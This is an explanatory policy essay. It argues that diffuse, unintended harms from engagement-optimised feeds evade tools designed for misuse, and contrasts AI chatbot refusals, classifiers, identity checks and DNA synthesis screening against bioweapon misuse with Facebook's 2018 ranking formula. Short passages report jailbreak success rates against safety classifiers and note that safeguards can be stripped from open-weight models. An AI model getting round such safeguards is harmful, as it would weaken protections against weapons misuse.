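# Why diffuse harms that nobody intended resist policy tools designed for misuse

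## The argument that misuse is easier to govern

Efforts to limit the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) have to deal with both intended and unintended harms. A person who means to empty a stranger's account might ask a chatbot to write a convincing email from a bank. That harm is intended. An unintended harm might follow if a social media company retunes the software that ranks posts in its feed so that people spend more time there, and over the next year many of them sleep a little less. The company may not even know about the lost sleep.

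The fraud is a case of *misuse*, which is harm that a person causes on purpose by using an AI system. The feed is a case of *metric optimisation*, which means adjusting a system to increase a measured quantity, such as clicks, watch time, approval ratings or revenue. The quantity is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something valued but hard to measure. Time spent, for example, stands in for whether people find the feed worthwhile. Recorded user activity such as time spent, clicks, comments and return visits is usually called *engagement*. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that such counts are easy to measure and optimise, but leave out the user's long-term cognitive health, the vulnerability of adolescents and the welfare of people who do not use the platform.

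The lost sleep is also a *diffuse harm*, one spread so thinly over many people that it is easier to see in totals than in any one person. In a hypothetical case where the new ranking made ten million people each sleep four minutes less a night, no doctor would notice the loss in any patient, but the total would be more than 660,000 hours every night.

There are familiar tools for dealing with the fraudster. The model can refuse the request, the supplier can run a *know-your-customer check* (verifying who a customer is, and sometimes why they want the product, before supplying it), and a prosecutor can charge the offender. Several writers on AI policy give reasons to doubt that such tools do much about the feed.

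### The argument in steps

No single author sets out the full argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from several. Most of them hold only part of it, and some would reject a strong form of the conclusion.

1. The tools that policymakers use against misuse work by singling out a person or a transaction.
2. Misuse supplies both. Somebody wants the harm, and to bring it about they must pass through at least one *chokepoint*, a step that a harmful course of action cannot skip and at which someone can stop it.
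3. Harms from metric optimisation lack them, for three separate reasons:
   - *No wrongdoer.* Nobody meant the harm, so there is no culprit to refuse, screen or charge.
   - *Diffuse causation.* The harm builds up from small effects on many people and passes through many hands, so nobody can trace a given injury to a given decision.
   - *Contested counterfactual.* Showing that the system did harm requires a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the system or with a different design, and people disagree about what that is.
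4. So the tools that work against misuse will not reach these harms.

Mia Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) comes closest to stating the first two steps. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorted incidents from a public database of AI harms by how the harm came about. Hoffmann argues that a measure can target an attacker or nefarious user, whereas the cause of an unintentional harm is harder to pinpoint and more parties have to act. On this account misuse is easier to address, but still not easy to stop, since a guardrail that keeps a model from writing phishing emails will probably keep it from writing other emails too. The wrongdoer can also be hard to identify. In 48 of 200 randomly sampled incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether a user had misused someone else's model or a developer had built one for the purpose,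 and the two call for different countermeasures.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives the plainest statement of the "no wrongdoer" reason: a system that predicts which content will maximise engagement, and then maximises it, has succeeded at its task, whatever else follows. Hoffmann calls the wider category *integration harm*, where a system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it, but it does damage because of the setting it is deployed in. One of Hoffmann's examples is the software Starbucks used to allocate shifts according to predicted store traffic. The design favoured cost savings, and workers got constantly changing schedules, often at short notice, with weekly hours that varied dramatically. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company wanted to cause them hardship.

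The Starbucks case also shows that one of the three reasons can hold without the others. Perhaps nobody meant to harm the workers, but a barista with an unworkable schedule could easily have named the employer who imposed it and compared it with the previous one. An argument that relies on all three reasons at once therefore covers fewer cases than an argument that relies on only one.

Most of the case for diffuse causation comes from *Beyond the individual* (2021) by Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium. She describes a "knowledge gap problem", in which AI systems are so opaque that people often do not notice that one has harmed them, and those who do notice struggle to demonstrate a causal link. She also describes a "threshold problem", in which each person's harm may be too small to be worth challenging, so nobody does. Her main concern is a further category, societal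 harm, which is damage to something everyone has a stake in, such as fair elections, and is more than the sum of the harms to individuals.

Lawyers distinguish *general causation*, whether something can cause a kind of harm at all, from *specific causation*, whether it caused this person's harm. In the sleep example, good statistics might establish general causation but leave every individual claimant unable to prove specific causation. Their claims may still succeed in court. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) accepts that some AI injuries are statistically detectable only across a group, and argues that joining many claims together gives courts a way to prove harm and assign remedies at that level. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, is more pessimistic, arguing that harms in complex systems arise from interactions and that investigators cannot always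 trace them to any one component or decision. This is a general thesis, though, and it doesn't establish how often a particular harm is untraceable.

The most careful treatment of the contested counterfactual is *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022), which examines what a judge would have to decide to apply draft US and European bills on the "amplification" of harmful content by algorithms. The judge would need a baseline against which to measure amplification. Twitter had one because it left 1% of users on the old chronological timeline when it introduced a ranked one in 2016. Researchers could later divide the reach of a set of politicians' tweets among users with the ranked timeline by its reach among users without it. Even then, the result depended on whether they measured amplification for individual politicians or for whole parties. Individual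 politicians' amplification had no association with their party, but the party totals could still differ.

Most platforms offer no such control group. A chronological feed of everything new on YouTube or Spotify would be useless, and even where such a feed is possible, it is not neutral, because it rewards whoever posts most often and has no defence against spam. One could compare with a textbook algorithm or the platform's previous version instead, but Stray and colleagues see no reason to call any of these the natural baseline. Simulating the alternative is also hard, since people post differently when the ranking changes. Researchers have tried to build substitutes. *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* argues that earlier work could not separate the algorithm's effect from what users wanted to watch anyway, and uses bots that copy real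 users' viewing patterns as one side of a comparison. These methods address only exposure, and proving harm also requires showing how viewers would have fared had they not seen the material.

The nearest thing to an official statement of the fourth step is Heidi Lund's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade. Lund argues that EU rules focus on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality, while lawful ranking and nudging have gradual effects on whole populations that are difficult to link to a specific actor or legal breach. Yet Lund proposes no new legislation, only stronger enforcement of existing laws. These include the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain listed kinds of society-wide risk, known as *systemic risks*. This recommendation suggests that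 Lund thinks the law can reach at least some diffuse harms.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Much of this thinking goes back to a short article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which observed that analysts were dividing the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covered unethical use, most clearly by people with malicious motives, such as making fake videos for political disruption. Accidents covered systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. They thought both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes (the person who misused the technology, or the system that went wrong) and so to measures aimed at that step, such as punishing culpable individuals or restricting obviously dangerous technology. They proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which asks how a technology changes the situation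 and incentives in which people act. Their example was the railways of 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

What separates the three views, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is the policy counterfactual that each one assumes, in other words whose behaviour would have to change for the harm to become much less likely. On the misuse view it is a malicious individual, and policy should work on that person's motives, incentives or access. On the accident view it is an engineer who ought to have been more patient, competent or cautious. The structural view starts from the assumption that in many situations changing any one agent would leave the level of risk about where it was. With an avalanche,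 they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. (The "contested counterfactual" in step 3 is a different matter. It concerns proof of what a system did, not the choice of whom to regulate.)

Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. They also found that engineers had switched the emergency brake off, fearing that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Hiring more careful engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

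This strengthens the "no wrongdoer" reason: nobody wanted the harm, and replacing the people involved would not have removed the risk. The harm may still be governable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts often do change such pressures through regulation and legal liability, and that the main obstacle in practice is regulators' lack of resources and competence. They expected far more trouble between countries, where no authority stands above the parties. They mention recommendation systems only in passing, as one of several current uses of AI, and it was later writers who applied the argument to feeds.

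*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a follow-up by Jess Whittlestone and a co-author, describes structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, and warns against treating it as a third category. The Uber crash involved both bad incentives and some incompetence. The spread of a model that fraudsters later use may also have structural causes, such as a research culture that rewards publication.

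### Is a known side effect an accident?

David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to the two original categories for a different reason. Krueger, an AI researcher, was writing about the risk of human extinction, but the argument also applies to social media. Krueger argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the technology and who should have known better. "A known side-effect is not an accident," Krueger wrote in the comments. Calling the disaster misuse suggests that those people set out to do evil. Neither term describes people who are "somewhat selfish" and accept a risk to everybody in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

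Some of the replies were about vocabulary. Rohin Shah answered that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, so the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, and that "structural" is the label that suggests nobody was in the wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes noted that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Seb Farquhar's comment that negligence lies between accident and misuse was more useful here. A comment under the post by Whittlestone and a co-author gives a fuller scale, borrowed from law, that runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to accident (something nobody could have expected the person to foresee).

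The harm from the feed can move along that scale without anyone at the company coming to want it. Suppose the company changes its ranking in January with no idea that sleep will suffer. In March its own researchers report the effect, and in April the company decides to keep the ranking because users are spending more time on the feed. The lost sleep was an accident in January, or at most negligence, but by April it is a known side effect.

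The "no wrongdoer" reason therefore conflates the claim that nobody *wanted* the harm with the claim that nobody *did wrong*. The first is often plausible, but the second does not follow from it and depends on what people knew and when, which outsiders can rarely see. Hoffmann concedes that intention is a spectrum, that many incidents come from negligence or even reckless disregard of foreseeable harm, and that the study counted doubtful cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. The half it classed as unintentional must therefore include some conduct that a court would call culpable.

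### Tracing harm and dividing responsibility

The other two reasons do not depend on anyone's state of mind. On tracing, the broadest recent survey is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises research on general-purpose AI for governments. The report says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source, and that it is uncertain whether existing liability law can cope. Harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is split between model developers, firms that build applications on the models, deployers and users.

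*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives an example in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. Each party's share of the responsibility is difficult to prove. Claimants also cannot see inside the system, and the paper describes a common remedy for this related problem, a rebuttable presumption of defect. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective unless the company shows otherwise.

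Neither passage is specifically about metric optimisation. In the supply-chain example a user does the damage, and Bengio and colleagues use non-consensual intimate imagery, which is clearly misuse, to illustrate costs that fall on outsiders. Misuse differs in having an offender, but tracing harm and dividing responsibility are difficult there too, at least once the question moves from the offender to the companies behind the tool.

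Three replies to the argument recur in the literature, and they can be tested against real cases. First, diffuse effects can have a concentrated source. A ranking controlled by one company may slightly harm millions of people, and Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models now underpin applications across healthcare, finance and education. Second, much law does not require intent. *Design regulation* governs how a company builds a product or sets its defaults, whether or not anyone meant harm. A *duty of care* is a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Strict and no-fault liability, which Tran (2026) considers for AI in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, does not require intent either. Third, a regulator can act on evidence about a population, whereas a court would need evidence of what caused one person's injury. Smuha takes roughly this model from environmental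 law.

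## A misuse case: requests for help with biological weapons

If policy tools designed for misuse work at all, they should work against someone who wants to make a biological weapon with the help of AI, because that person would probably have to deal with several companies before anyone came to harm. They would put questions to a chatbot through an account that the AI company can inspect and close. Later they might order DNA from a firm that makes it to specification.

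*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and the first harm leads to wider damage. The tools in this case mostly act before the first harm. Refusals, account checks and DNA screening make the act harder, while criminal law threatens to punish anyone who tries.

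### At the AI company

Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July.

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this depends on recognising them. If someone asks outright for help with a weapon, the model can decline without knowing anything else about them. Most questions about biology don't reveal the asker's purpose. A student revising for an exam, a vaccine researcher and an attacker might all ask in the same words how a virus enters a cell. Such questions are *dual-use*, meaning that the answer serves good and bad purposes alike. Bernardi and colleagues point out that restricting a model's knowledge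 of virology could reduce the risk from bioterrorists but also hinder students and scientists who are trying to learn or to fight disease. OpenAI's *Preparing for Future AI Capabilities in Biology* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model discusses dual-use topics but withholds actionable steps, though the company accepts that experts would find the detail useful.

Companies also run *classifiers*, separate programs that scan a conversation as it happens and block it if it falls into a forbidden category. The best-known figures on how well they work come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mumford and colleagues, 2025), which reports a test of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Because the prompts were synthetic, the 4.4% doesn't measure how likely a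 determined person is to succeed. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a later version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Even a very low rate of false alarms matters when attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a million comes from a real attacker, and that the classifiers catch 95% of those and wrongly block 0.05% of everything else. In a hundred million conversations, they would block 95 from attackers and about 50,000 from innocent people. Only about one blocked conversation in 500 would come from an attacker, so a block is very weak evidence of bad intent.

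This is one reason to look at the account as well as the message. According to the same OpenAI document, a blocked response can trigger an automated review and then a human one, after which the company may suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. A reviewer who can read the account's whole history is more likely to work out what the person wants. But a ban does little if the person can return under another name, so some companies have added know-your-customer checks. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before giving their developers access to some of its most advanced models. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-stage proposal called "Know Your Scientist", which borrows from anti-money-laundering rules and moves the check from what a user asks to who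 the user is.

An identity check would help the vaccine researcher, whose employer could vouch for a question that looks suspicious on its own. But the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, and that person would presumably have passed the check. It can establish a name and an employer, but the company still has to infer why the person is asking.

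It is also unclear how much the refusals prevent, because that depends on what the attacker could have done without the model. Researchers call the difference the model makes *uplift*, so the contested counterfactual arises in misuse cases too. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress* reports that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. But SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study to explain why chatbots had not made novices more capable, and found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Models have improved considerably since then, so the study is weak evidence of what a novice could do today. An AI company can refuse without resolving this uncertainty, at least when the request is openly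 for a weapon, because nobody with a legitimate purpose loses anything.

All of these checks work only if the company still runs the model. With an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download, no company monitors the conversations and there is no account to close. Bernardi and colleagues add that small teams with access to the weights can cheaply remove some safeguards, and that even closed models can leak or be stolen. Some developers therefore now remove dangerous material from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with cyberattack material for a model it released in October 2026, whose weights it later made public. The Next Web reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell but stayed far above its predecessor's. This safeguard can survive an open release because it needs no information about users. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish between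 them, so if a developer removed virology material, the student would lose as much as the attacker.

### At the DNA supplier

A genetic design cannot infect anyone while it exists only on a screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis, which turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material, as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains how a supplier screens orders. The company compares each order with sequences linked to pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If it finds something of concern, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

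The supplier is in a better position than the chatbot because it can compare the order with a list and hold the order for days while the customer produces documents. But checking the customer still requires judgement. Zakaria and colleagues note that the criteria for a legitimate customer are often qualitative and open to interpretation, and that incomplete reference data lead to both missed threats and false alarms. In one test they cite, nearly all the suppliers approached filled a fictitious organisation's orders, which they should have stopped.

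Some weaknesses are easier to repair. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* says that researchers reported a flaw in the screening software in October 2025, and that its makers had shipped fixes before their paper appeared. Such a repair is possible because the check happens at a known point and its maintainers know what it is supposed to catch.

For most of its history screening was voluntary, and it still largely is. The United States has gone furthest towards enforcing it. In 2024 the government made it a condition of federal research funding that laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, and on 5 November 2026 it replaced those rules with stricter ones. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what changes by October 2027, when the policy takes full effect:

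- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency (NIST) has tested, and keep records for at least eight years.
- Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions.
- Laboratories that break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

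None of this binds a buyer who takes no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American human-pathogen research has no federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the new rules, quotes several biosecurity experts who welcome the rules but see gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that machines already in use are exempt. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money to do the required work in the short time it has.

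Gammack says that a supplier that screens may lose orders to one that doesn't. Suppliers have asked to be regulated for this reason, and AI companies support them. The Decoder lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among those who signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) dates the letter to 3 June. A Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge this bill with a House bill and pass the result early in the next session.

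The UK's October 2024 guidance covers customers, sequences and benchtop machines, but compliance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national screening rules were "divergent or absent". White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* lists mandatory screening, recordkeeping and reporting among the proposal's provisions. Mehta and Hopkins give the maximum penalty as 5% of a company's annual global revenue and expect adoption in 2027. As of December 2026, none of the US, the UK and the EU has a binding rule in force that covers every supplier in its market.

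Foreign suppliers are a bigger gap. Zakaria and colleagues cite data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it, so the true number is probably higher. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of companies screening orders and customers by 2030, which would require a much higher number. Mehta and Hopkins are fairly hopeful that American purchasing power can help. Suppliers anywhere would have to meet US requirements to sell to US customers, and they think this could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. They also note that large Chinese suppliers have joined the industry's voluntary scheme, even though China has no national screening policy.

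Zakaria and colleagues compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but are hard to get through when stacked. If the checks are independent, three that each stop 70% of attempts would together let through less than 3%. But an attacker can line up the holes by looking for the weakest supplier, and Zakaria and colleagues conclude that the least stringent combination available determines how much protection there is. Gronvall adds that screening synthetic DNA leaves other routes open, and would like more funding for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak. Not every misuser would therefore have to pass through a chokepoint. Many would, and screening makes the attempt harder and more likely to attract attention.

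Much of this system also regulates people who mean no harm. An American university could lose funding because one of its researchers bought from the wrong supplier, and under the EU proposal a supplier could be fined for failing to screen even if all its customers were honest. These rules exist because of attackers, but a regulator can enforce them without finding one. Misuse policy therefore already works partly by placing duties on companies that sit between the wrongdoer and the harm, whereas the argument's first step supposes that it works only by singling out wrongdoers.

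### In court

Criminal law depends most directly on intent. US federal law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A prosecutor who can prove that purpose does not have to wait for an outbreak or show what would have happened without the chatbot. The suppliers' records are useful because they connect a person to an order. Bernardi and colleagues observe that although punishment comes after the event, it is mainly valuable as a threat beforehand. That threat is presumably least effective against people who expect to die or never to be caught.

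An outbreak can be hard to trace even when the culprit is known. According to the Hindustan Times article, British personnel at Fort Pitt tried in 1763 to spread smallpox among the Indigenous population with items from a smallpox hospital. Letters from the time show their intent, but whether they caused the outbreaks that followed is still unsettled. Nobody intended the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, yet investigators were able to trace it, largely from the pattern of cases across the population. Officials had blamed contaminated meat for dozens of deaths. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant, and further inquiries linked them to an accidental release.

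Biological misuse can thus also have many contributing causes, and people can dispute what would have happened otherwise. It is easier to address because the authorities can often act before either problem arises, when someone recognises a request or an order as dangerous. This advantage mostly disappears when the danger can't be recognised, as with dual-use questions, or when nobody is checking, as with open-weight models and suppliers that don't screen orders.

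### Four hours on a feed

Now suppose someone opens a social media feed at eight in the evening and puts the phone down at midnight, an hour later than they meant to go to bed. The feed keeps supplying posts, so they never make a request that anyone could refuse. A classifier that scanned every post would find cooking videos, football and a friend's holiday, all lawful and mostly pleasant.

Closing the account would punish the person whose sleep the rule was supposed to protect. An identity check would confirm that the user is who they claim to be, and an age check would show whether they are a child, which matters for some rules. Neither would reveal a suspicious purpose, because the user only wanted to relax. A prosecutor would have no offence to charge, because it is legal to make the videos and to watch them for four hours.

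The platform could stop everyone after a fixed time without knowing anyone's intent. But this would interrupt people who had enjoyed the evening as well as those who regretted it, and to tell them apart the platform would need to know what each would otherwise have done, such as sleep or watch television. The DNA supplier avoids this problem because it can check an order against a list of dangerous sequences. A similar list of posts could not identify this user's evening as harmful, because none of the posts was harmful by itself.

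## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the dispute over what it caused

If no single post in an evening's scrolling is harmful, the next thing to examine is the system that selected and ordered the posts. In January 2018, Facebook began ranking its News Feed by a measure called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this system because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021 about how the company had designed the measure and what its staff later learned about it. Critics say that the change rewarded anger and made politics more hostile. The documents give fairly good support to the claim about anger, but the effect on politics is much harder to establish.

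### How the ranking works

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), writing from inside Facebook, describe how the system ranks posts in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* When someone opens the app, the system collects the posts it could show them, usually more than a thousand, from the friends, groups and pages they are connected to. A simple model narrows these to about 500. More powerful models then estimate how likely the person is to like, comment on or share each post, based on their past behavior. The order of the posts can depend on which estimate is used. For example, someone may be more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. The system therefore combines the estimates for each post into one score, sorts the posts by it, and then makes a few adjustments, such as breaking up a run of videos.

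The score is a weighted sum. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), pieced the 2018 formula together from Facebook's public descriptions and the disclosed documents. In simplified form it is:

score = closeness × [ w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + … ]

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and the other P terms work the same way. Each w is a weight that sets how much an action counts. Closeness is a multiplier based on the relationship between the user and whoever posted. Machine-learning models predict the probabilities, but people at Facebook chose the weights.

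Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents, gives the weights for the first half of 2018. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text, was worth 5. An RSVP to an event was worth 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare, meaning roughly one with at least five different words, was worth 30. The multiplier was 0.5 for two members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (The Wall Street Journal's list, which *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes, puts an RSVP at 30.)

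Suppose two neighbours post about the town library. One is pleased that it will open on Sundays, and the other is furious about the cost. The weights below are as reported, but the probabilities are invented. The reader is equally close to both neighbours, so the multiplier makes no difference.

| Post | Like (×1) | Reaction (×5) | Significant comment (×30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
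| Furious | 5% | 8% | 4% | 0.05 + 0.40 + 1.20 = 1.65 |

The furious post ranks first, with more than twice the pleased post's score, although the reader is four times as likely to like the pleased post. Most of the furious post's score comes from the small chance that the reader will comment. A comment calling the neighbour ridiculous would count as much as one agreeing. The reader's closeness to the people posting could reverse the order. If the pleased post came from a friend with a multiplier of 1 and the furious one from a stranger, the pleased post would score 0.70 and the furious one about 0.50.

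Nobody in this example chose to promote anger. The staff who set the weights valued comments, the model predicted that this reader might write one, and the neighbour wanted to complain. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to press coverage of the documents for this reason. Facebook had given the same weight to all five new emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"), so it had not singled out anger. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that picking an emoji takes an extra step, which suggests a stronger emotional reaction to the post than a like does.

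Narayanan explains that engagement is a convenient proxy because it gives companies feedback on every post within moments. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* gives a reason to expect this proxy to be skewed towards quick emotional responses, which are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements and so easier to predict. A system that learns from behaviour will therefore tend to learn what provokes people.

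Formulas of this kind are still in use. Twitter was the first major platform to publish one, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted at the time. X (2026), as Twitter is now called, describes its current score as a sum of predicted actions, each multiplied by a weight. Actions such as blocking or reporting the author have negative weights, so a post ranks lower if the user would probably block its author. But a post that makes people angry enough to reply, but not to block anyone, can still rank high.

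### What people at Facebook knew

Facebook adopted Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) because people were commenting, liking and resharing less. According to Metz, staff put the first version together in just over a month at the end of 2017. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, then used the results to predict how much more people would post after each kind of response. The weights MSI gave to interactions therefore reflected both what users valued and what kept them posting.

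Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, explained the change to CNN at the time by saying that Facebook had been slightly overvaluing the time people spent and undervaluing their interactions with each other. Narayanan thinks the closeness multiplier was a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family, even if that somewhat reduced short-term engagement. The change succeeded by the company's own measures. An internal note from November 2019 says that during 2018 the change increased likes and comments, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at the feed.

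When Facebook decided in 2017 to count emoji reactions five times as much as likes, one staff member warned that users might see a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In November 2018 an internal researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true for other popular publishers. The researcher predicted in a memo that some publishers would exploit this to their audience's detriment, and compared the feed to fast food. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*.

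In April 2019 Facebook staff wrote up complaints from several European political parties, which said that engagement with positive posts and policy posts had fallen sharply since the ranking change and that they had responded by posting far more negative material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties described a cycle of negative campaigning they could not escape. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has run a nasty campaign has a motive to blame Facebook. But some of them were admitting to something unflattering, and they could have quietly exploited the system instead of complaining about it.

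Facebook changed the formula several times in 2020. It cut the weight of reshares to 1.5, Narayanan reports, after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. It had already cut the weight of the "angry" emoji from 5 points to 1.5, and in September staff announced it would fall to zero. According to the July proposal for that change, the team discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

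The weight on comments stayed high, at least in the first half of the year. In the library example, even if every reaction to the furious post were angry and counted for nothing, the post would still score 1.25 and rank first. Narayanan suspects that the cut to reshares backfired, because posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments. He adds that nobody outside the company can be sure without more documents.

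In another attempt at a fix, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to recognise them. The first working version suppressed objectionable posts, but people also opened the app less often. According to Narayanan, the company then deployed a weaker version.

A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. She also said that it was based on a significant amount of research, that the company ran three tests on subsets of users before the launch, and that it continually updates the formula in response to research and feedback.

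### Does knowing make a wrongdoer?

None of this suggests that anyone at Facebook wanted more hostile politics. Whether anyone was at fault depends partly on the date. The worst charge would be negligence if nobody had thought about controversial posts before the launch, but an employee did raise the risk, and a colleague replied that it was possible. If the people who approved the weights had heard about this, the case moves closer to recklessness. By the end of 2018, a manager who had read the research on negative comments and kept the weights would have been accepting a known side effect.

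A company may "know" something only in the sense that a researcher has posted it on an internal forum, even if nobody with the power to act has read it. The notes are therefore good evidence of what researchers thought but much weaker evidence of what senior managers understood. The 2018 memo linked negative comments to clicks but did not show that readers came to dislike their opponents more, so someone could have read it and known that the product rewarded outrage without knowing whether it damaged democracy.

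Facebook's decision about the "bad for the world" model is harder to excuse. The company had identified a harm as its own users defined it, built a remedy, measured the remedy's drawbacks and chosen a weaker version. But companies often make such trade-offs, and whether this one was wrong depends on how serious the harm was and how large the full remedy's drawbacks would have been. Deciding whether a company has breached a duty of care requires the same kind of weighing. The American cases against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over teenagers' mental health raise a similar issue.

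The Polish party also made choices. It wrote its own posts, and its staff knew they were making the campaign nastier. Prosecutors could not charge them, because negative campaigning is legal. As at Uber, replacing them would probably not have helped, since the next team would have faced the same incentives. But here one company, Facebook, had set the incentives and could alter them by changing a few numbers.

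Engineers can change the numbers in a ranking formula, but Narayanan argues that they have very little control over what the ranking does to a platform. MSI is a good example if a measure meant to bring friends together ended up favouring divisive posts. Limited control is a reason not to treat every bad outcome as a choice, but also a reason for a company to watch the results closely and act on what its researchers find.

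Facebook made an identifiable decision and received warnings about it, but it was not a wrongdoer in the sense that misuse policy requires. To hold the company responsible for making politics more hostile, someone would still have to show that the decision had that effect.

### Experiments with other feeds

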